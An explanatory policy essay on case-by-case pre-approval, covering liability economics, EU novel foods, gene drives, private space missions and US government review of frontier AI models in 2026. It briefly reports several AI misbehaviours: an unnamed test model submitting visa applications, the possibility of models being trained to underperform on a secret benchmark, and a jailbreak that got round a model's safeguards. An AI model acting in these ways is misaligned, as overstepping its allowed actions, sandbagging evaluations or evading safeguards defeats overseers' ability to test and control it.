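# Case-by-case approval of novel activities: space missions, gene drives, novel foods and frontier AI

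## What case-by-case approval is and where it is used

Case-by-case pre-approval requires a public authority to review and approve each instance of an activity before it starts. Most people know it from medicines, where a company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has examined it. Governments also use all or part of this approach for activities too new to fit any general rulebook. The European Union applies it to foods that Europeans have only recently begun to eat. The United States is trying out a voluntary version for unusual private space missions. Scientists have urged case-by-case approval for gene drives, genetic elements that can spread through a wild population. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to the most capable AI models before release.

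The procedure has six stages, though individual laws merge or skip some of them.

1. Trigger: a legal test settles which activities need approval.
2. Application: the company or research group describes what it wants to do and hands over its evidence.
3. Review: officials, often with outside scientists, examine the evidence and ask for more where it falls short.
4. Decision: the authority refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as a limit on place, quantity or users.
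5. Supervision: the authority checks that the applicant keeps to the conditions, and the applicant reports accidents and new findings.
6. Withdrawal: the authority suspends or cancels the approval if the activity turns out to be more dangerous than it looked.

The last stage helps only where someone can still stop the activity, for example by ordering a cereal bar off the shelves. An authority cannot remove a gene that has already spread through wild mosquitoes.

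Governments have other ways to control a risky activity. A general rule sets the same requirements for everyone, and anyone who meets them may begin without asking permission. The new US state laws on advanced AI mostly take this form. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Under developer licensing, a regulator approves the company and its safety practices instead of each release, much as a driving licence covers the driver and not each trip. Under notification with a waiting period, a company announces its plan, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead unless the authority intervenes.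 Large US mergers work this way. Under liability rules, anyone may act without approval, but those who cause harm must pay for it afterwards.

### When it makes sense to act before harm

Liability is the obvious alternative to approval in advance, because it costs the public little until something goes wrong. In the classic comparison of the two, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought existing law followed these factors fairly well, with liability covering ordinary accidents and direct regulation applying most heavily to serious hazards to health and the environment.

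The ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit matter so much because they determine how much of the harm from an accident a company takes into account. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) supposes that a company spends an amount x on care, that the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and that an accident does harm h. Society does best when the company chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a company with assets y and a probability q of being sued minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), so it behaves as if the harm were only q · min(h, y).

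To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a probability of 1/(1 + x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. The best level of spending is then $99 million, which lowers the probability to 1 percent. A company with assets of $100 million cannot lose more than that, so it spends only $9 million and leaves the probability at 10 percent. If, in addition, only one accident in four leads to a lawsuit, it spends $4 million and the probability is 20 percent. The company can follow every rule and judge the risk correctly and still spend this little, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

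In the same analysis, Shavell also found a weakness in regulation. He assumed that the regulator knows the average harm that companies might do but cannot tell one company from another, so it has to set a single standard of care. The safer companies then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. Under case-by-case review, the authority can learn how applicants differ by studying them one at a time. But most of what it learns comes from the applicant, who usually knows the activity best and wants approval. In an extension of the analysis, however, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not, and can correct for their tendency to underestimate it.

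Shavell found that approval in advance and liability generally work best together. The official standard should then be somewhat lower than if approval were used alone, because the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. But if a company's assets are small enough, or a suit is unlikely enough, liability adds nothing and safety depends entirely on regulation.

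Another reason to control whether an activity happens, as well as how carefully people do it, comes from liability law. Courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which those who cause harm pay for it only if they took too little care. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, pointed out that a careful company then pays nothing for the accidents that care cannot prevent, and so does too much of the activity. This excess grows with the amount of harm that remains despite care. Strict liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, would correct this, but only for companies that can afford the compensation.

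Liability has a cost advantage over case-by-case approval, because a review system spends money on every application, including the harmless ones, whereas liability costs arise only after harm occurs. That advantage is smaller than it seems, since several estimates that Shavell cites suggest that the liability system uses up a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

The comparison assumes that the company and the regulator between them know the risk, but with a first-of-its-kind activity, perhaps neither does. The argument for prior review then has to be that a small, contained test can produce some of the missing information before anyone takes a step that is hard to undo.

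### Private space missions

A US company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket, and another from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) if its spacecraft transmits. If the spacecraft takes pictures of the Earth, the company also deals with the Commerce Department's remote-sensing office. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* gives satellite servicing, commercial space stations and manufacturing on the Moon as examples of activities that existing regulations do not clearly cover. Permission for such a mission is called mission authorization.

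An executive order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to design a process for approving novel space missions, and in March 2026 the department's Office of Space Commerce proposed an opt-in certificate for each mission. The company submits a single application, which all the interested agencies review together, while the FAA, the FCC and the remote-sensing office keep their own licences. In November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce chose four participants for a pilot and published a first version of the form for comment. The process is still an experiment. The March proposal binds neither the agency nor the public, so it does not yet make it illegal to fly without the certificate. There was probably no general rule before this because companies had flown few such missions, and a refuelling craft, a space station and a lunar factory pose different problems.

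### Novel foods

The EU's regime is the fullest legal example of the three. *Novel Food*, a page by Germany's federal risk assessment institute (BfR), defines a novel food as one that people in the EU did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and that falls into at least one listed category. The categories include foods with a new molecular structure and foods made from microorganisms, fungi or algae. Luxembourg's food safety portal (2016) lists chia seeds and rapeseed protein as examples. Bread treated with ultraviolet light to raise its vitamin D content also counts, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2015/2283*. Genetically modified foods do not count, because a separate regulation covers them.

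The cutoff date in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) is the day the first EU law on novel foods took effect, which lawmakers kept for continuity. The regulation has applied in full since January 2018. The European Commission now decides on every application, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses safety, as the Finnish Food Authority's *Novel food regulation* describes. The same reform set time limits and created a simpler route for traditional foods from outside the EU. Bread and cheese never went through such an approval process, but their centuries of use provide rough evidence of safety that a new algal oil lacks. Lawmakers also could not easily write one safety standard for novel foods, because the main feature these products share is that Europeans have not been eating them.

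### Gene drives

Animals carry two copies of most genes and pass on one at random. If a scientist alters one copy in a mosquito, about half of its offspring inherit the alteration. A gene drive raises that share, at best to nearly all. *Advancements and Future Prospects of CRISPR-Cas-Based Population Replacement Strategies* illustrates a design in which the altered gene comes with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the unaltered chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying from the altered one, so both chromosomes then carry the change.

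Suppose that ten mosquitoes in a population of 1,000 carry one copy of a genetic alteration, that the mosquitoes mate at random, that their numbers stay constant and that the alteration neither helps nor hurts them. With ordinary inheritance, about ten in every 1,000 will carry it in each later generation. With a perfect gene drive, an offspring lacks the alteration only if both parents lack it, so the share of mosquitoes without it is squared each generation, going from 0.99 to 0.99² to 0.99⁴. The number of carriers reaches 275 after five generations, 724 after seven and 994 after nine.

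In practice, carriers of a gene drive may have fewer young, the copying sometimes fails, and the target species can evolve resistance. Even so, Imperial College London, where researchers have built such drives, expects that a drive inherited by more than 90 percent of offspring could alter a whole mosquito population in under two years from a few released insects. The main motive is to control malaria. A drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite, or make females sterile so that the population collapses.

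Not all genetically modified insects carry a gene drive. The research consortium Target Malaria has developed a mosquito that fathers mostly sons, which do not bite. Its *Genetically Modified Male Bias* states that the mosquito carries no drive and that the inserted gene passes to the usual half of offspring. After a field release, the gene would gradually disappear, probably within two wet seasons, according to an estimate in the consortium's *Non gene drive genetically modified male bias mosquitoes*.

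Approval depends on the country. In Burkina Faso, the consortium imported the male-bias mosquitoes for laboratory work in 2022, after national regulators had approved the import and the local community had agreed. In the United States, the National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) found that the three agencies that share the regulation of biotechnology, for food and drugs, agriculture and the environment, lacked clear lines of authority over gene drives. Regulators had designed their methods for things that don't spread. Genetic engineers usually try to limit the spread of an alteration, and the federal guidelines on ecological risk dealt mainly with toxic chemicals.

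The academies also doubted that one rule could fit all gene drives, because the effects depend on the species and its place in the ecosystem. They called for careful analysis of each proposed release and for testing in phases, first in the laboratory, then in confined trials and only then outdoors. They were wary of relying on a second drive to repair a bad release, because it might not undo the ecological damage. Drives also cross borders, so a government that approves a release can effectively decide for its neighbours. The field has moved slowly since. In November 2026 *Malaria control*, an explainer on the news site SciDev.Net, still described gene-drive research as "nearing Africa".

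### Frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It consists largely of weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Further training shapes how the model follows instructions and which requests it refuses. The developer learns about many of the model's abilities only by testing it after training.

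CSIS traces the White House's current interest in reviewing AI models before release to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Executive Order 14409 followed in June and set out a framework under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to models before deployment.

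Deployment means making a model available for use, and it can be limited to the company itself or to selected customers, or extended to the public. It is rarely a single event. The leading developers release new versions every few weeks or months, and between versions they can change the safeguards or the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. What a model can do also depends on the software around it. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, that works through a long task step by step with little supervision. Testing a set of weights in a chatbot therefore shows only part of what the same weights can do in an agent.

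Users reach most frontier models through the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, block a customer, repair a fault or shut the model down. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot in practice get the copies back. Releasing open weights therefore resembles releasing a gene drive more than releasing the male-bias mosquito, because the decision cannot be reversed later.

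Frontier AI shares several features with the three older fields. The activity is new, and experience with earlier models is an uncertain guide to the next. The possible harm is large and hard to estimate. CSIS reports that US state bills on frontier AI define catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The richest developers could pay for a billion-dollar loss, so by Shavell's reasoning the argument for acting early is strongest for harms far above that amount, and for harms that victims could not trace to a particular model. There are also few applicants. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has evaluation agreements with five companies, which is close to the number of participants in the space pilot.

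Frontier AI develops faster than the other activities, and the object under review is less fixed. Target Malaria released a small number of sterile male mosquitoes in 2019 and monitored the results for two years before moving on to the next strain in a laboratory in the country where the release took place. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in such a period. An approved food keeps its recipe and a satellite keeps most of its hardware, but a developer can add new tools and safeguards to an AI model the week after its review. It is therefore unclear whether an authority can approve AI one instance at a time, and what would count as an instance.

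## How the United States began reviewing frontier models one at a time

No US statute requires a developer to get approval for a new AI model. The reviews that began in 2026 rest on voluntary agreements, an executive order, one compulsory restriction under export law and several requests from White House officials. These vary widely in legal force, so the table separates the government's actions at each step from the companies'.

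| 2026 | What the government did | What companies did | Binding on the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners only | |
| 5 May | Announced more testing agreements | Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements |
| 2 June | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it | No |
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic shut both models off for everyone | Yes |
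| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with about 20 companies | No |
| August | Finished the review framework without publishing it | Mainly large companies read it | Officially voluntary |
| October to December | Set up the Super Intelligence Force | Six companies agreed dates for outside audits | No |

### From Mythos to the May agreements

When Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April, it gave the model only to a handful of partners, in a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Each company picked its own partners, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. Developers were therefore releasing their most powerful models in stages before any official asked them to. Over the following months,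 the government gained a say in who took part in the early stages and how long those stages lasted.

CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, both before and after release. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, reports that the Commerce Department widened the arrangement on 5 May, adding Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI and renegotiating the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. These versions help testers because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

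The department said the agreements were for evaluating models before deployment and researching their capabilities and risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). These reviews do not end in a decision to approve or block a model. White House officials were already discussing whether to add one. They were considering a formal government review of all new models, but some preferred a system that let the government see each model first but not block it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

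The milder option went into a draft executive order, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May in front of the leaders of the main AI companies. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it began. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become licensing and slow American companies down. Trump said the order might endanger the country's lead over China.

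The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. They warned that without a settled process, a White House under pressure would have to improvise the government's response to the next dangerous model. Trump signed a revised order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, which cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30.

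### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about securing the government's own computers. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test for deciding which models need attention and a framework for giving the government access to them. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

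The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tasks used to score an AI model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The agencies choose a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The trigger is thus a secret measurement of ability, unlike the trigger in EU food law, which depends on eating habits that anyone can look up. It is also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was not unusually good at hacking would not meet the threshold.

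The director of the NSA makes the designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed among those consulted on the designation itself. Tillipman regards this as the order's main flaw. The government already had a civilian office with testing experience and publicly announced agreements, but the president gave the decision to an intelligence agency that uses a classified standard.

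Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks. Those 30 days come before the planned release to "other trusted partners", not necessarily before the public launch. The order does not limit how long the model may then stay with those partners.

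Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get a model that can find them. Elsewhere in the order, Trump named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need help getting access to such tools.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May already included this disclaimer, because its drafters expected critics to see the framework as disguised licensing. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thinks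 the NSA has wrongly designated its model has no remedy under the order.

The order has three of the six stages of case-by-case approval: a trigger, a kind of application and a review. It has no test for approving or refusing a model, no conditions of approval and no procedure for withdrawal. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral Congressional Research Service report for lawmakers, also pointed out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that dangerous models could escape review if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the testing period was too short.

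The president probably could not have gone much further alone. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, a mandatory permit system would have needed an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly have stopped a system without that support. OpenAI promised within days of the signing to take part, and Anthropic called the order an important step.

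### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used a power that did not come from the order. It told Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The quotation is from Anthropic's statement, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute.

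The restriction applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because providers of online services do not usually know their users' nationality, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, in the United States and abroad, to make sure it complied.

The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak of Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and the White House worried about China gaining access. If this account is right, officials were reacting to a weakness in the safeguards found after deployment, rather than carrying out the kind of review before release that the order describes.

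Anthropic then negotiated. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was back for a limited group by 29 June, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The public had been without Fable 5 for nineteen days. Anthropic did not explain the change in the notice, so outsiders could not learn from it what the next developer would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

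The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". An essay in the Harvard Law Review found this a strained fit for AI models. A user's potential access to answers that a model has not yet produced is hard to count as a release of technology, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access is not release. The government could in principle have put the model weights on its list of controlled items, but the category for weights would have come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. A developer who sued might therefore have a fair chance against a second order of this kind.

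In terms of the six stages, this was a withdrawal without an earlier approval. It took effect at once because Anthropic could still switch its models off, which a developer that has released its model weights cannot do.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to release the model only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The report relies on a single unnamed source, but OpenAI soon confirmed the main point.

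On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had "approved" the participants. OpenAI wrote in its announcement only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which would give the government much less control than the power to reject them. OpenAI did say that it was limiting the preview at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

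OpenAI also said that officials supported a wider launch soon if the extra testing raised no concerns. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light". By then the government had shaped the release of a specific model: officials saw its capabilities in advance, asked for a restricted first stage, knew or chose the participants, and signalled when that stage could end. They did this before the framework required by the executive order was ready, so any standard they applied to GPT-5.6 came from another source.

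In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had ordered in June. Officially, it coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, but CNBC's sources described a larger role. One said the clearinghouse would let the White House decide which companies could use new AI models, and another expected future partner programmes to need explicit government approval. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves, would lose that discretion.

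### The unpublished framework

At the start of July officials were still negotiating with the companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not released it.

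The government has a good reason to keep part of such a framework secret. If it published the benchmark's tasks, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which methods worry the NSA. Tillipman accepts this argument for keeping the test questions secret, but not the standard, the meaning of a designation or the way to contest one. Driving test questions are also confidential, but learners know what the test covers and what happens if they fail.

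Secrecy also divided the industry. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that mainly large companies had read it. Developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. The text is of particular interest to them because releasing weights to trusted partners first and to everyone later is very different from widening access to a hosted service. According to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), officials discussed open-source models while preparing the framework, and staff from the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the meetings. The outcome of those discussions is unknown.

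It is also unclear how the framework treats foreign governments. Axios could not establish whether any would qualify as trusted partners. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The question matters most for Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models and has its own agreement with Microsoft. If American agencies insisted on testing first, the British testers would have to wait or accept a later version, but any rule the framework has on this is not public.

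### Whether this amounts to licensing

The White House denies that it approves AI models. An official told CNBC in July that companies took part in tests and meetings voluntarily, and that they alone decided when and how widely to release a model. The official pointed to the executive order, which does support this account. No statute backs the framework, and OpenAI described a request, not a command, for GPT-5.6.

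Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the opposing case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the administration's powers together amount to one. The administration now sets the standard for new models, decides who gets them early and influences when the public can have them. The export controls add a threat to the government's requests. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best product off the market, so it had good reason to agree when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

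Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, reached the same conclusion. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June, he called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. That prediction proved wrong within two weeks, when Fable 5 returned and GPT-5.6 was approved, both before the framework was finished. His complaint about missing criteria still applies, because the government let both models through without publishing any.

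The government can also exert pressure as a customer. Tillipman expects agencies to favour suppliers whose models have been through the review, first by giving them an advantage in bidding for contracts and later perhaps by making review a condition. FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud computing, similarly began as guidance for agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them and eventually entered the law. On this view, the disclaimer in section 3 could be sincere and still make little difference. The largest developers all want federal business, and earlier in 2026 they had seen the Defense Department label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, though a court temporarily blocked the label.

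The disagreement is about what would happen to a developer that refused. A licence is compulsory because acting without one brings a penalty. None of the accounts of GPT-5.6 describes officials threatening a penalty, and OpenAI did not refuse, so it is unclear whether one would have followed. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence than Conner suggests, because the reported trigger was a jailbreak, not a refusal to cooperate with a review. But it does show that the government was willing to shut down a model at a few hours' notice on uncertain legal authority, and any company deciding how to answer an informal request would take that into account.

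The White House is therefore right about the law, but Conner and Ball better describe what happened in June and July. For those two months at least, a leading American developer could not safely release its best model to the public without first finding out whether the administration objected. This arrangement had the main effect of a licensing system but few of the usual protections, such as published criteria, a decision deadline or a right of appeal, and it left room for favouritism.

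Both critics accept some role for the government. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review, and Ball would have independent auditors examine the companies. Sacks objected to the restrictions themselves. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded by warning that other countries would not follow American rules and that the United States could lose the AI race by slowing itself down.

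### The Super Intelligence Force and the autumn releases

By the end of September the administration had looked beyond individual models to the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting the president. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Trump called the promises "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce them.

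On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, who had helped to stop the first version of the executive order. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to work out what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The period began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it ends on 12 February 2027.

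Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. At the first meeting, its members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models. The report's scope is broader than that of the June order, which has a single benchmark for hacking ability. The members discussed no new laws or rules, but they planned a system through which developers would give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Such reporting belongs to the supervision stage, which the executive order lacks.

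In early December the six companies accepted dates for the promises they had made in September. By 31 December each is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to check compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Such an audit examines the company's practices and could cover many releases at once, so it is closer to developer licensing than to case-by-case approval, though no regulator grants a licence.

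Meanwhile, the administration may have continued to review individual models. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that one of several new bills in Congress would require approval before release, in effect formalising the administration's current approach. This suggests that close observers of Washington believe the reviews continued after the summer, but it is weak evidence about any particular model.

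Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and models in Google's Gemini 4 series all came out in the autumn. It is not publicly known whether the NSA designated any of them as covered frontier models, whether the government used its 30 days or whether officials asked for changes. A launch without visible delay could mean that the government tested a model and was satisfied, that the model fell below the secret threshold, or that the developer never submitted it.

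## What triggers review: defining the novel and catching the unforeseen

An approval system needs a test for deciding who has to apply. Lawmakers can list the activities that worry them or write a catch-all for anything no existing rule covers. A list is clear but covers only what they have already thought of. American officials have been trying to write a catch-all for private space missions since 2016. Four administrations have produced versions, but Congress has passed none of them, partly because the drafters could not agree on how much to cover and which department should be in charge.

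### Article VI and the three licences

The duty to approve private missions comes from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States had companies planning communications satellites. Article VI was a compromise that lets companies operate in space but makes each country internationally responsible for what its companies do there. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by that country. The article makes no exceptions, so it is itself a catch-all.

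Britain carried it into domestic law in that form with the Outer Space Act of 1986, which set up one licence for everything British nationals do in space except use radio frequencies. The United States regulated one industry at a time, starting with radio in 1934, then launches in 1984 and pictures of the Earth in 1992. The launch law followed the first successful private American launch, for which a small company had to satisfy more than 20 federal agencies, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the Office of Space Commerce's Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026).

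These three licences suit a communications satellite well, but they don't fully cover a robotic craft that grips and refuels another company's satellite. The craft needs a launch and a radio, so it falls under two of the three licensing systems, but neither was designed to assess whether the gripping is safe. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) told Congress that the existing licences gave the government no straightforward way to ensure that such missions complied with the treaty.

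In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a think tank that favours light regulation, Dunstan (2026) disputes that this is a legal gap, arguing that Article VI is not "self-executing". On this view, it binds the US government but puts no duty on a company until Congress passes a law. A country that supervises lightly does not break the treaty just by doing so, but it accepts a higher chance of having to pay for damage. If Dunstan is right, an activity nobody foresaw, such as a factory on the Moon, is lawful until Congress legislates otherwise, whereas if Article VI itself requires permission, it is unlawful until an agency approves it.

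### Moon Express and the first draft

In 2016 Moon Express, a start-up that wanted to put a small lander on the Moon by the end of 2017, had raised $30 million of the $55 million it needed. It could not raise the rest without some assurance that the government would let the craft fly, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Moon Express Receives USG Approval for Lunar Lander* (2016), but no agency was responsible for giving that assurance.

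So Moon Express used an existing procedure to get approval. Before the FAA licenses a launch, it reviews the payload, consulting other agencies about security, safety and treaty obligations. The company applied in April and volunteered extra information about how it would avoid interfering with other spacecraft or contaminating the Moon. The FAA approved the lander on 20 July. A month earlier, George Nield, who ran the FAA's space office, had called the arrangement "a band-aid fix because the system is broken", SpaceNews reported.

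Formally, the approval covered one launch and set no precedent. The company's chief executive thought it did set one, because the next applicant would know what to submit. TechFreedom doubted that the FAA had the power to approve operations on the Moon, since the agency's statute covers launch and re-entry. The method also depended on the applicant's cooperation, because the agencies would have had little to examine if the company had withheld the extra information.

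The Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted a sturdier process. Its report, sent to Congress four days before Moon Express applied, included a draft law that would have required anyone under US jurisdiction to get authorization from the Transportation Department for any mission in outer space. The draft exempted missions for which an existing licence was "sufficient to fulfill" the treaty obligations. The office did not want general safety rules yet because most of the new missions were experiments, so agencies would have examined each mission separately.

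The problem with this trigger is the exemption. To find out whether it needed permission, a start-up would have had to decide whether its radio licence fulfilled a treaty obligation of the United States, and the government's own lawyers might have disagreed about that. *White House Report Endorses FAA Oversight of Commercial Space Missions* describes how companies in already licensed industries had feared an extra layer of bureaucracy, and the exemption was meant to reassure them. Congress did not take up the draft.

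### The rival plans of 2023

Republicans in Congress wanted to give the job to the Commerce Department rather than Transportation. The House passed a bill to do so in 2018, and it nearly became law. Commerce's space office exists to help the industry grow, which probably made it appeal to people who wanted light regulation. Haffey (2024) argued for giving the job to the FCC instead, because the Commerce office was an inexperienced regulator that had a budget of $500,000 in 2016.

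The House tried again in 2023 with the Commercial Space Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a company whose spacecraft no other agency licensed would apply to Commerce for a certificate, which Commerce would have to grant unless it found one of a few grounds for refusal within 60 days. The bill's findings (House Science Committee, 2023) treat the United States as already complying with Article VI and describe the purpose as relieving companies of administrative burdens. The bill's supporters were writing a catch-all to give companies certainty, and did not think anything dangerous was escaping control.

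The Biden White House released a competing draft on 15 November 2023, the morning the committee was due to consider the House bill. Under this draft, the Transportation Department would regulate missions with people on board and the transport of materials in space, while Commerce would regulate uncrewed activities such as debris removal. The White House's *Section-by-Section Analysis* (2023) reasoned that Transportation already oversaw launch and re-entry and should be able to protect passengers for the whole mission. Federal agencies supported the division, according to TechTarget's *Agencies support regulating commercial space industry*. The National Space Council's outside advisers mostly sided with the House.

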